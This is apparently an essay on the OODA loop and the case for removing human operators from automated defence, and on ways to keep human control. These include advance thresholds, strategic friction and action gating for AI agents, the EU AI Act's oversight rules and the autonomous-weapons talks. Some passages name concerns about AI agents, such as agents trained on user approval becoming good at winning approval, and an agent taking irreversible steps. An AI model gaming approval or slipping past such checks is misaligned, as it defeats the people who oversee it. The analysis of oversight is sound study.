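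Even if people agreed on where each cycle starts and ends, they could still disagree about which side is faster. Suppose the town's rival fires in one second without human approval but needs a week to update its software whenever the drones change shape. The town takes eleven seconds a shot, but its operators notice the new shape on the first night and the commander changes the settings the next day. The rival shoots eleven times as fast, but the town adapts seven times as fast. Which of these cycles matters more depends on how often the enemy changes its drones.

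Boyd knew that each side in a conflict has many cycles. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, quotes him as saying that cycles take longer at higher levels of organisation, and that the faster rhythm of the lower levels must work within the slower rhythm of the higher ones for the whole to hold together. Removing the operator shortens only the lowest cycle. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, an essay for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a military research centre in Germany, doubts that the model works beyond a duel between two pilots. He argues that when many people run interdependent loops at different speeds, the weak points multiply and the model explains less.

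Defenders answer that Boyd cared about relative speed. In *Shaping and Adapting*, a Marine major's thesis, Tremblay (2015) complains that the Marine Corps came to stress absolute speed and efficiency instead. He may be right about Boyd, but comparing two sides' speeds still requires measuring both, and a dispute over when the loop starts affects both measurements.

Business competition sometimes produces public figures that anyone can compare. Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean* uses the contest between the motorcycle makers Honda and Yamaha, in which Honda brought out 113 new models to Yamaha's 37. Armies don't publish lists of their decisions. Rushing, Hersch and Xu (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare*, were still proposing measurable attributes for a framework based on the loop, because existing approaches made it hard to tell when one side had gained an advantage.

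A short cycle can also be wasted. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, pointed out in August 2026 that people's beliefs and relationships keep changing at their own rate, however fast a command system runs its decision cycle. If the enemy changes its plans once a day, a headquarters that reassesses the enemy's intentions every ten minutes makes 144 assessments for each change.

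### What would count against the claim

Chuck Spinney, one of Boyd's closest associates, defended him in *Speed versus Quickness* with an example that shows why the claim about speed is hard to test. In it, B normally gets through the loop faster than its adversary, A. A spends months convincing B that an attack will come at point 2, watching how far B believes it and feeding B more of what B expects. A then attacks at point 1. B immediately rushes to the wrong place, discovers the mistake and falls into confusion. Spinney says Boyd would argue that A had the quicker loop, because A controlled the pace and shape of events.

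Spinney's historical example is the Allied landing in Normandy in June 1944. The Allies invented an army under General Patton to make the Germans expect the landing near Calais. They were reading German codes, so they could check that the trick was working. Hitler held back his tank reserves long enough for the Allies to secure the beaches. German units in the field ran faster loops than the Allied units opposite them, but Spinney places the Allies inside the German loops at the higher levels of command.

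This is persuasive as history, but it makes "the quicker side wins" useless as a prediction. If the side with the faster cycle loses, Spinney's reasoning makes the other side the quicker one, so no outcome could contradict the slogan. Richards comes close to making it true by definition when he writes that anyone who produces uncertainty, panic and collapse in an opponent is operating inside the opponent's loop, "regardless of how you draw the 'loop' itself". A commander deciding whether to keep the operator can't rely on the slogan if the quicker side can be identified only after the battle.

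Johnson lists this problem among the standard criticisms and answers that Boyd never meant the loop as a tested model. He calls it a helpful analogy, like the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder" for describing how crises get worse. The Australian Army Research Centre's *OODA versus ASDA* likewise treats the loop as a metaphor whose strength is its simplicity, and warns against treating it as an accurate account of command. Rao, in *The Use and Misuse of the OODA Loop*, compares it to Freud's id, ego and superego, an insightful scheme that was popularised before enough empirical work had been done.

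This is a fair defence of Boyd, though it gives up the tempo argument. An analogy may help a commander think about what the operator does, but it can't show that she will win by removing the operator. Some admirers claim more for the loop. The strategist Colin Gray called it a "grand theory", and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Blind Strategist* quotes him with approval. Unlike an analogy, a grand theory of strategy needs evidence.

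The claim would become testable if, before looking at who won, historians assessed how long each side took to respond when the situation changed and how accurately it understood the situation. If slower responders won about as often as faster ones, that would be evidence against the idea that the shorter cycle wins. Evidence against Boyd's fuller claim would be that armies that understood the situation collapsed as often as armies that misunderstood it.

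Records of the second kind sometimes exist. One of Boyd's favourite examples was the Soviet invasion of Manchuria in August 1945. According to the website that carries Spinney's essay, the Japanese had thought an attack unlikely before the spring of 1946. The Soviets moved their forces some 6,000 miles in three months, attacked on three fronts and won in 11 days. A historian could establish the Japanese error without knowing who won. Slightly East of New attributes the defeat to that error as well as to tempo, but a single campaign can't show how much each contributed. The Soviets also had over 5,000 tanks, which may have contributed too.

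Richards cites the military scholar Stephen Biddle, who found that since 1900 the larger force has won about 60 per cent of the time and the more technically advanced force about half the time. The finding about larger forces is testable because scholars can count soldiers without knowing who won. Richards uses these figures to argue that something else must decide battles, but he offers no similar count for decision loops.

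### Speed and quickness

Frans Osinga, a Dutch F-16 pilot who wrote a long study of Boyd's sources, gives the fullest support for the complaint that the slogan misreads Boyd. In extracts quoted in TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed*, he describes an actor who reacts very fast to events but is repeatedly surprised. This actor has gone round the loop many times without learning anything, because they interpret each new observation through the same old beliefs. A drone-defence computer that mistakes cheap decoys for drones has the same problem, and doubling its speed would double the rate at which it wastes interceptors.

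Richards argues that it is sometimes better to be slow. He cites Ward, Liker and colleagues (1995), who found that car makers could design cars faster by delaying decisions, because not having to revisit a decision saves time later. A team that decides in a week but has to start again twice takes three weeks, so a team that gets it right in two weeks finishes sooner.

Richards finds the same patience in the pairing of cheng and chi, which Boyd took from Sun Tzu. The cheng is what the opponent expects, and it holds his attention. The chi is a sudden blow from elsewhere. A commander may prepare the cheng for months, but has to deliver the chi too fast for the opponent to make sense of it. Speed still matters to Richards, but he argues that good orientation tells a commander when to use it, and that a side that goes through four steps at a steady rate can't produce this irregular rhythm.

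Tremblay blames the misreading partly on military schools. Most instructors didn't have time to work through all the briefings, so they passed on the drawing of four steps in a circle. But the slogan also has some basis in Boyd's own work. Osinga concedes that the idea of winning by going round the loop faster is "not incorrect" and that Boyd "frequently suggested as much". Richards claims that Boyd never said that going through a loop more quickly gave a decisive advantage, which is hard to reconcile with Boyd's 1976 slide on tempo.

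At most, this objection shows that the tempo argument can't rely on Boyd's authority. The slogan might misrepresent Boyd and still be true, and Boyd might have rejected it and been wrong. A commander who had never heard of him could still see that one operator can't approve thirty launches in a minute.

### Robinson and the German generals

Boyd's authority would be weaker if his history was bad. *The Blind Strategist* (Exisle Publishing, 2021), by Stephen Robinson, a former instructor at Australia's Royal Military College, argues that it was. Boyd drew heavily on German commanders of the Second World War, who exaggerated their army's skill after the defeat. Robinson also accuses him of trusting Basil Liddell Hart, a British writer who tried to claim credit for the German method of attack.

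The most serious evidence comes from conferences in 1979 and 1980, where Boyd and his associates questioned two of the generals, Hermann Balck and Friedrich von Mellenthin. The generals contradicted much of what their questioners believed about German warfare. Robinson says that Boyd ignored their answers, left his theory unchanged and so misled his audiences.

Brown, who has written a book on Boyd and the Corps, answered from Boyd's papers. Robinson had argued that Boyd never revised his ideas, citing a 1978 version of "Patterns of Conflict" that predates the conferences. The archive holds 33 slide versions of that briefing, several of them later than the one Robinson cited, and 44 versions of Boyd's other briefings, all from after 1980. Brown also found recordings of Boyd discussing Liddell Hart. Around 1986, Boyd told congressional staff that Liddell Hart's book was "a lot of garbage".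 In a 1989 talk he named Liddell Hart only six times, compared with 37 for Sun Tzu and 46 for Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war.

Brown refutes the charge about Liddell Hart and shows that Robinson lacks the evidence to call Boyd a deceiver. His defense of Boyd on the generals is weaker. He admits that the conference transcripts raise "entirely valid questions". Although he shows that Boyd kept revising his slides, he quotes no revision in which Boyd corrected his account of the German army.

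The Strategy Bridge's reviewer, Rob Ehlers, a retired Air Force intelligence officer with a doctorate in military history, accepts that Boyd refused to change his views when the evidence changed, breaking his own rule about rebuilding concepts. Ehlers explains that German commanders mostly wanted to surround and destroy the enemy's army, and that the confusion they caused was usually a bonus. But he thinks Robinson goes too far. The Germans won repeatedly from Poland in 1939 to Greece in 1941, often by speed and surprise. Ehlers still finds the loop useful at every level of war, while Robinson would limit it to tactics.

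If Ehlers is right about the Germans, their victories are poor evidence that confusion alone defeats an army. That would remove one historical support for both the tempo argument and the defenders who say Boyd's real lesson was about the enemy's mind.

### Critics who write about AI

Johnson starts from the importance Boyd gave orientation and reaches the opposite conclusion to Kendall. He argues that commanders shouldn't hand orientation to machines because it depends on experience, culture and judgement. The systems he discusses learn patterns from past data, while people can also reason to the best explanation of something they have never met, notice when their own thinking is going wrong, and improvise. War keeps producing situations that are in no data set, and he considers the resulting failures "structural", so a patch can't fix them. In 2021 Daniels listed more practical problems: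 image recognition worked badly outside certain conditions, software couldn't tell what an object was for from its form, and analysis tools needed huge amounts of specific data.

Advances in AI have made most of these claims about ability out of date. As of 2026, general-purpose models can recognise objects in unfamiliar photographs, work out what they are probably for, and do tasks they were not specifically trained for. To find an unknown software flaw, Anthropic's Mythos has to form an explanation of unexpected behaviour and test it, which is the kind of reasoning Johnson attributed only to people. His article covers only "narrow" AI, built for one task such as recognising faces, and today's models are no longer narrow in that sense. He granted that a general AI could run the whole loop without people and outwit any human opponent.

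Computers' progress turns Johnson's main argument against the human operator. If orientation matters most and a machine orients better than the operator, Boyd's ranking favours the machine. Anyone who defends the operator solely because computers have poor judgement has accepted Kendall's condition of 2026 and must drop that defence once a computer meets it. Johnson's point about missing data still holds for nuclear war, because two nuclear powers have never fought one, but generals lack that experience too.

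Other parts of the critics' case don't depend on how clever the machine is. Daniels argues that a quick decision may be worse than one taken when it hurts the enemy most, and that a side can go through its own loop so fast that it loses track of what the enemy is doing. A very good machine might wait an hour before acting, and that delay could look like a failure under Hegseth's order to report "operational cycle-time" every month.

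Daniels also cites a 2020 RAND war game in which widespread use of AI and autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The machines had trouble responding to signals of de-escalation, which better models may well read correctly. But decisions at machine speed also made the conflict in the game escalate sooner. A better model doesn't remove that problem, because a leader still has less time to call off an exchange.

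Johnson takes a related point from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complex systems. If the parts of a system are tightly coupled, meaning that each immediately affects the others, a fault spreads before anybody can step in. The operator's ten seconds loosen the coupling whatever the operator does with them, but the delay helps only if somebody can use it to notice the fault. Without the delay, even two reliable machines on opposite sides could respond to each other in ways that neither side's engineers had foreseen.

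Johnson also warns that senior commanders with live pictures of every fight will want to direct junior officers from afar. The juniors will then get less practice at deciding for themselves, which they will have to do when the enemy jams the radios. Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, expects commanders to face a "digital fog of war", in which several AI systems of uneven reliability each reinterpret an event until nobody is sure what happened. More reliable models would reduce this confusion, but a commander still wouldn't know which to believe when two of them disagreed.

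Johnson also asks which national interests a country should sacrifice its soldiers for, and when it should sue for peace. A machine might one day answer such questions well, but that would not settle who has the right to answer them.

### What survives the objections

The case for automatic missile defence doesn't depend on the loop, so it is unaffected even if the critics are right on all four counts: armies don't go round in circles, nobody can time a whole side, the slogan fits any result, and Boyd meant something else. A crew may do several things at once, but it still has to approve a shot before firing it. That approval has a clear start and end, and if it takes longer than the time available, the missile hits the ship. The example of the thirty drones is also a matter of arithmetic.

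The OODA loop doesn't support the broader claim that an army which takes people out of targeting, planning and command will beat one that keeps them in. Supporters of that claim would need evidence from contests in which somebody timed both sides, and Boyd doesn't provide it.

Boyd's authority doesn't help those who want to keep the operator either. Johnson and Raska rely on his view that orientation matters most, which is no easier to measure than the slogan about speed. If the loop is too vague to prove that the operator must go, it can't prove that the operator must stay.

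Boyd's account is still useful as a warning about where to look for mistakes. Spinney and his colleagues coined the term "incestuous amplification" for what happens when a side's beliefs distort what it observes, so that each new observation seems to confirm them. Spinney thinks Americans have done this to themselves in choosing targets for drone strikes. The town's crew runs the same risk if the operator checks the computer's identification by looking only at the computer's screen. The commander can test for this without any theory of war by flying some decoys and a few light aircraft past her own radar, then counting how many the computer gets wrong and how many of those the operator catches.

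## The case for keeping control by advance limits or a slower pace

A commander who has tested her radar by flying decoys past it knows roughly how often the computer is wrong and how often the operator catches the mistake, but she still has to decide what the computer may do alone. Several writers accept that machines are faster than people but still want people to keep control. Some would have the commander set in advance the conditions under which the gun may fire. Others would make the machine wait whenever a mistake would do lasting damage.

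### Three stages to "predict-act"

Sam White (2026), deputy director of the Center for Strategic Leadership at the US Army War College, argues that the American armed forces are dismantling Boyd's loop, often without noticing. In the first stage he describes, computers merge observing and orienting into one step, which he calls recognition. The F-35 fighter, for example, combines its radar, cameras and data links into a single picture on the pilot's visor, and the pilot only has to decide and act. In the second stage, computers forecast what the enemy might do next, but a person still chooses the response. White's examples include software that uses terrain, supply routes and past movements to predict, days ahead, where an enemy will dig in.

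In the third stage that choice disappears. The system makes one prediction with a confidence score and acts as soon as the score passes a level someone set in advance. White calls this "predict-act". Weather forecasters have published probabilities for decades, but in these systems the score can trigger a weapon. White counts the Phalanx gun, the Aegis system and Israel's Iron Dome as predict-act systems, along with Ukrainian attack drones that steer themselves through the final approach when the enemy jams their radio link.

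White thinks a predict-act system wins differently from Boyd's pilot, who gets ahead by changing the situation faster than the opponent can make sense of it. The system strikes before the opponent has acted, and nobody on its side needs to understand why the opponent was going to act. White's stages begin from the four-step circle, and a reader commenting on White's article objects that a ready-made picture on a visor improves observation rather than speeding up orientation. The reader adds that a confidence score reflects choices about data, labels and rewards that people made months or years before deployment. If so, engineers now do some of the orientation when they build the system.

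White wants commanders to control the trend in advance rather than reverse it, an approach he calls putting "humans-before-the-loop". They would set the confidence level a system must reach before it acts. When its confidence is low, the system would default to a defensive or non-lethal response, or stand by. Circuit breakers and filters for unusual data would warn commanders of possible deception, and special teams would attack their own side's AI to find its blind spots. At random intervals, staffs would also reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind a machine-produced plan.

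### One rule, and three ways it fails

Suppose the commander of the town's defences adopts this rule. Between dusk and dawn, over the fields to the north, the gun fires by itself at any object the computer rates at least 95 per cent likely to be an attack drone. It holds fire on everything else and alerts the operator.

The commander has chosen the place, the hours, the kind of target, the level of certainty required, and what happens in cases of doubt. The computer then selects the particular objects to shoot at by scoring each blip and comparing the score with 95.

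White doesn't explain how to pick the number, but decision theory offers a way. Let p be the chance that the object is a drone, D the harm a drone does if it gets through, and A the harm of shooting at something innocent. Assume that the interceptor always hits. Holding fire then costs p × D on average, and firing costs (1 − p) × A, so the gun should fire when

p > A / (A + D)

If the commander thinks that shooting down a light aircraft is 19 times as bad as letting one drone through, the threshold is 19/20, or 95 per cent. In a tense standoff, where a wrong shot might start a war, she might put the ratio at 999, which raises the threshold to 99.9 per cent. During a raid, with every civilian flight grounded, a wrong shot may only waste an interceptor. If that is a quarter as bad as letting a drone through, 20 per cent is enough. White, without giving numbers, also recommends near-certainty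 in a murky crisis and a lower threshold in fast defence. Setting the threshold therefore involves a moral judgement, which the commander can make over an afternoon, with advice, while the operator would have ten seconds.

The formula works only if the scores are accurate, so that 95 of every 100 objects rated at 95 per cent really are drones. An unforeseen situation can make the scores inaccurate. Suppose the computer was trained on nights when half of all blips were drones, and a certain echo is 19 times as likely to come from a drone as from a light aircraft. It correctly rates that echo at 95 per cent. Then a neighbouring city falls, and so many people flee in small planes that 99 of every 100 blips are light aircraft. The odds that the same echo comes from a drone are now 19 to 99, or about 16 per cent. The computer still rates it at 95 per cent, so about five of every six objects it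 fires at because of that echo are aircraft carrying refugees.

Old data can do the same. Suppose the computer checks blips against a list of regular flights that nobody has updated for a year, and the air ambulance has since moved to a new base. The helicopter crosses the fields on an unlisted route and scores 96, with no indication in the score that the list is out of date.

Deception is worse, because the enemy can learn a fixed rule. After a few nights of probing, it knows what draws fire and sends cheap decoys that score 97, which use up the town's interceptors one by one. Or it gives its real drones the outline of a light aircraft, so that they score 80 and go to the operator. If thirty of them arrive in a minute, the operator again has too little time to judge each one.

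White's remedies help with some of this. A team told to attack the system would probably think of disguised drones, though perhaps not of refugees in small planes. A circuit breaker that stops the gun after three launches without a confirmed drone would limit the number of refugees it killed, but an enemy who knew about it could first send three decoys to trip it. Standing by is a safe default only when it is safe to wait, and if the gun holds fire while a town is under attack, people there could be hurt.

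### A point that somebody can inspect

The out-of-date flight list is the easiest of these failures to prevent, because somebody only had to look at the date. In *The Hour That Worked*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Burak Oktenli argues that however fast an operation runs, its design should preserve a point at which others can check who authorised the force and whether the data behind it was still valid. He bases this on two American operations against Iran. One was planned for years. The other was run at great speed, and a missile hit a school based on data about nine years old.

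Oktenli, like White, wants to move human judgement to a time when people can exercise it properly. He distinguishes this from pre-delegated authority, which gives a commander on the spot discretion in advance to use force within set rules. In a scripted raid, the planners settle nearly everything and the crew carries it out. The town's threshold rule is closer to delegation, except that it gives the discretion to a computer.

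He raises and answers two objections. The first is that a few sites watched for years are easier to hit correctly than a long list drawn up in days. He accepts this, but replies that the school wasn't hard to find and that no step in the process required anyone to ask whether the old data was still accurate. The second is that no army can script every operation. He accepts this too, and says he is asking only for the inspectable point.

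Allies have a practical reason to want advance limits or a slower pace. Under NATO practice, a country that contributes forces can hold a "red card", the right to refuse a strike that breaks its own rules of engagement. To use it, the country's officer has to see the proposed target, the intelligence and the legal basis before the strike goes ahead. If the whole cycle takes seconds, the country formally keeps the right but can't exercise it. An ally can, however, examine rules, thresholds and test results a week beforehand.

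Oktenli does not specify what the inspection should consist of. For the town, it could be a single page, signed each evening, that records the rule, the threshold, the date of the flight list and the results of the latest decoy test. To keep the inspection from being skipped on a busy evening, the commander could also give the data an expiry date, after which the gun would again need permission to fire.

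### Out of the loop under another name

The obvious objection to advance limits is that they take the person out of the loop and so don't amount to control. Nobody can intervene between the score and the shot, however carefully the commander drafted the rule. White comes close to conceding this when he writes that in predict-act "the person no longer decides whether to act". Governments that have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than a decade conceded it too, in a provisional text from December 2025 drafted by a group of government experts (GGE on LAWS). *Rolling text* (2025) allows a weapon to count as autonomous even if a human operator sets the parameters of the target.

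Landmines show that someone can set the conditions that trigger a weapon in advance and still decide almost nothing about who it will kill. Whoever buries a mine chooses the place and the weight that will set it off, but weight doesn't distinguish a soldier from a child, and the mine may stay armed for decades.

Supporters of advance limits can reply that this is a reason for tighter limits, and the same draft lists ways to tighten them. When a weapon operates by itself, states should restrict its types of target, the duration and area of its operation, and the number of engagements. They should also prevent it from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including by learning during use. A cap on engagements is the crudest of these limits and the most dependable. If the gun may fire thirty times a night without permission, it can make at most thirty mistakes a night, however badly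 the computer identifies targets. A ban on learning matters because a computer that retrained itself overnight could change what a score of 95 meant after the commander had chosen it.

The complaint is right about the label, but its force depends on how much the person decided in advance. A rule for ten hours over empty fields leaves few surprises, while the same rule over a city, with no end date, resembles the mine. People who agree on this can still disagree about which limits are enough. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey told the expert group that "control and human judgment" should not be read as requiring constant direct control, and spoke of autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) called for an explicit ban on systems that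 inherently lack meaningful human control, because the draft only directed states to ensure such control. It also expressed regret that the drafters had removed an earlier requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible. Without that requirement, a commander could set a threshold on a score that nobody can explain to her.

### Friction for AI agents

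Advance limits suit a gun that does one thing, but they are harder to write for an AI agent, a program that chooses its own steps toward a goal. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that nobody can list all of an agent's possible sequences of actions beforehand, so testing before release can't replace supervision while the agent works. They also argue that supervision usually takes the form of a stream of requests for approval, which tires the people whose attention it depends on.

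They propose slowing the agent at chosen moments so that the person has to think, which they call "strategic friction". With "action gating", the agent stops before a consequential step until someone explicitly verifies it. It may also offer several options, since people might approve a single recommendation too quickly. With "pre-commitment", reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, so that the agent's answer doesn't anchor theirs. Reviewers might also be prompted at a high-stakes moment to name the assumption their approval rests on. Friction works together with "bounded autonomy", a form of advance limit that specifies what the agent may do without asking.

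Suppose a company has an agent tidy its file storage. The job takes 200 steps, such as listing files, sorting them and copying them to an archive, and ends with three mass deletions of the originals. If an employee spends a minute approving each step, the job takes more than three hours of her time, and each deletion gets no more attention than any other step. If the agent stops only before the deletions, she can spend ten minutes on each and finish in half an hour. Before looking at the agent's list of folders to delete, she writes down which ones she expects to see. If the payroll folder is on the agent's list but not on hers, she has found either a mistake or something she didn't know.

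Mitchell and colleagues also suggest ways to check that the pause achieves something. An organisation can plant known errors in the agent's output and count how many the reviewers catch. It can check whether reviewers spend longer on complicated requests than on simple ones. It can also make sure that reviewers don't benefit from approving requests. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that watching reviewers this closely is workplace surveillance, and that an employer might use the results to judge their performance.

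One objection they consider is that people will adapt to agents, just as people learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. Another objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that users tend to reward fluent and agreeable systems, so training on users' approval could produce agents that are good at getting approval. They also cite some early evidence that people may dislike systems that make them think harder. This is more damaging to their proposal, because a company that builds in pauses could lose customers to one that doesn't.

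### Slowing everyone at once

The main trouble with a slower pace, in business as in war, is that the side that pauses may lose to the side that doesn't. One way around this is a rule that makes everyone pause together, as stock exchanges have had for decades.

American exchanges tightened their rules on trading halts after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading helped drive prices down within minutes. If the S&P 500 index of large companies falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13 per cent, and at 20 per cent the market closes for the day. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent in the last 35 minutes of the day doesn't stop trading. The exchanges halted trading under these rules four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

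During a trading halt nobody can trade, so fast programs have no advantage over people and nobody loses by waiting. The trigger is also clear and requires no judgement about why prices are falling. But economists have long worried that traders who see a halt coming will sell faster to get out first. In January 2016 China introduced halts at falls of 5 and 7 per cent, then dropped them within days, after the market had hit both levels twice.

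Exchanges can do this because they own the place where trading happens. A government can do something similar for AI products by making pauses or stop switches a condition of sale, and the European Union's AI Act partly does this. *Article 14*, the Act's rule on human oversight as published online by the European Commission, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job, a school place or a loan. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when something goes wrong, and interpret its output correctly. They must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. They must also be able to override the system or halt it in a safe state, with a "stop" button or something similar.

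Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each action. Oversight measures have to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The one compulsory pause applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum if the law considers it disproportionate, although a wrong match in those settings can do a great deal of harm.

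None of this applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a starting date of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The first group had been due in August 2026. Governments gave final approval to the delay on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it will not cover the town's gun.

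Article 14 seems poorly suited to AI agents. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out that most agents aren't automatically high-risk, and that people struggle to supervise agents that work at superhuman speed or in groups. They add that an automatic kill switch needs a trigger specified in advance, so it has the same difficulty with unforeseen cases as the threshold rule. The clause on automation bias also has a weakness. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier describe an uneven division of responsibility between the companies that build the systems and the organisations that use them. A builder can warn about the bias, but only the reviewer's employer decides how many cases the reviewer must clear in an hour.

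### What the weapons talks decided

For weapons, the equivalent of the exchange would be a treaty. Campaigners have argued for years that a treaty should guarantee "meaningful human control". In practice they mostly ask for advance limits, although the phrase suggests a person at the controls. The British campaign group Article 36 (2025) counted limits on targets, duration, area and scale among the core elements of such control, along with predictability and informed moral and legal judgement. The December 2025 draft also called for a way to deactivate a weapon in time. A drone that circles for an hour could meet that requirement, but an interceptor that hits four seconds after launch could do so only by destroying or disabling itself.

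The expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, with a set of elements for a future agreement. The report's definition covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The lawyer Aurel Sari calls this a significant diplomatic breakthrough but a mixed success in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts covered only weapons whose parts were "functionally integrated", while the final one refers to parts "operating together". In a network, one sensor may find the target, another confirm it and a third system fire, and the combination can change from one engagement to the next. Sari raises the legal concern that nobody can necessarily say in advance which parts make up the weapon. Oktenli's principle has the same problem, because an ally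 can't inspect a combination that doesn't exist until the weapon is fired.

The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the experts met, then held a review conference in Geneva. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. The conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to any. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Magnus Løvold, who campaigns for binding rules, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that at about two in the morning the text still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by half past three both had been removed. The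 conference decides by consensus, so any one country can block a decision.

No treaty requires all armies to slow down or adopt the same advance limits. The draft limits still only describe what careful states might do, so a commander who adopts them can't assume that her enemy has.

### Which acts can wait

Without a common rule, the reply to the fear of losing has to be that many pauses do no harm. The harm from a delay depends on how long the opportunity lasts. If an officer takes an hour to approve a strike, a bridge will still be there, but a missile launcher that moves every twenty minutes will be gone. The company with the file-tidying agent has no enemy, so the half-hour delay takes only half an hour of somebody's time.

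A commander can also give the crew more time to decide. If the attacking drones fly at 50 metres a second, a radar post three kilometres further out gives the crew an extra minute, enough for one operator to judge six more blips. The tempo argument tends to leave out this half of Boyd's advice, which improves the ratio without making the town's defenders any faster.

The two positions are compatible if acts are sorted by whether people can undo them, the test that The Cipher Brief's contributor applied to cyber defence. The town's computer can track every blip, sound the alarm and jam a drone's radio at machine speed, because the operator can reverse these actions a moment later. The agent can copy files all night for the same reason. Deleting the originals is irreversible and can wait, so a person should approve it. An officer should also approve any strike on a building chosen from a map,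 after checking the map's date. An irreversible act that can't wait, such as firing at a missile five seconds away, is harder. The commander has no time to intervene, so her only control is the limits she set beforehand. Those limits should be tightest in these cases, with a short duration, a small area and a cap on the number of shots.

It is hard to sort acts by whether they can be reversed. Small reversible steps can add up to something irreversible, as when an agent disconnects a hospital's computers one at a time. An act is also reversible only if everyone affected by it leaves time to reverse it. Putting air defences on alert is easy to reverse, but a nervous neighbour with its own automatic systems may respond before anyone does so. White fears that two predict-act systems could set each other off in this way.

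An agent that chooses its own steps will also encounter acts that nobody has classified as reversible or irreversible. White's preference for restraint suggests treating these as irreversible until someone has looked at them. The agent then has to pause the first time it encounters each new kind of act, and after that the organisation can decide whether the agent still needs to ask. If the organisation never decides, the requests pile up and the reviewer starts approving them without reading them.

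## Does the side with the shorter cycle win?

The tempo argument's first premise is that the side with the shorter cycle wins, which implies that delay loses fights. If delay rarely lost fights, pauses and limits set in advance would need much less justification. People who defend the premise usually cite the air war over Korea, where American F-86 Sabres fought Soviet-built MiG-15s from December 1950 until the armistice of July 1953.

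### Sabres and MiGs

Just after the Korean War, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the US Air Force counted 792 MiGs shot down for 78 Sabres, about ten to one. Boyd found this odd, because the MiG climbed and accelerated better. He credited the Sabre's bubble canopy, which let the pilot see more, and its hydraulic controls, which let him switch quickly from one manoeuvre to the next. He concluded that Sabre pilots got round the loop faster and left their opponents disoriented. Douglas Samuelson repeats this account in *Agility wins* (INFORMS, 2010) and adds that differences in armament, speed and training were too small to explain the result.

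Much of the loop's reputation grew from that explanation. In *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, Robinson finds the ten-to-one figure in books by Hammond, Richards, Osinga and others. Gray cited it when he called the loop a grand theory. Robinson accepted the figure too, in *The Blind Strategist*, until the historian Michael Hankins told him it was almost certainly wrong.

The Air Force's counting rules favoured the Sabre. By 1952 it accepted gun-camera film as proof of a kill even if nobody saw the MiG go down, and a Sabre that reached its base but never flew again didn't count as a combat loss. Later estimates of MiGs shot down per Sabre lost include 8.2 (Kenneth Werrell), 5.8 (Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson), and 1.1 to 1.5 (Thomas Cleaver). All of them put the Sabre ahead, but the highest is about seven times the lowest.

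Dildy and Thompson's breakdown weakens Boyd's explanation more than the lower total does. The Sabres shot down only 1.4 MiGs for each loss against two elite Soviet divisions, but about nine against all other MiG units. The Sabre had the same canopy in both cases, so the canopy can't explain the difference, but pilot skill can. The Soviets rotated whole divisions at once, so when the elite ones went home in early 1952, their replacements had no veterans to learn from. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *MiG Alley*, which puts the ratio at about eight to one, also credits better-trained American pilots.

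Boyd's defenders could reply that training also shortens a pilot's loop, so the elite Soviet pilots were simply quick. That may be true, but then the theory predicts nothing beyond "better pilots win".

Other causes had little to do with anyone's decision cycle. American pilots waited over Chinese airfields and attacked MiGs as they took off or landed. Two Soviet divisions suffered almost half their losses between January and August 1952 this way. The Sabres also had better gunsights and flight suits. Some MiGs went into a spin at very high speed, and Sabre pilots got credit for aircraft they had never fired at. Robinson calls the spins a design flaw unrelated to the loop, but that isn't quite right, because a pilot with a Sabre behind him is more likely to fly too fast, and Boyd would have counted that as a success for the Sabre pilot.

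The kill ratio is also a poor measure of who was winning. The MiG pilots' main task was to stop American bombers, and on most days they avoided the Sabres. Boyd arrived in late March 1953, when Sabres had become more numerous and the Soviet pilots were trying not to get killed so close to the end of the war.

A cleaner test would compare early Sabres with later models, which had more responsive hydraulic controls, flown by similar pilots against the same MiG units. Even that would test only the controls, not the speed of the pilots' decisions, which nobody timed. Storr doubted that aces went round a loop at all.

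### Machines against pilots

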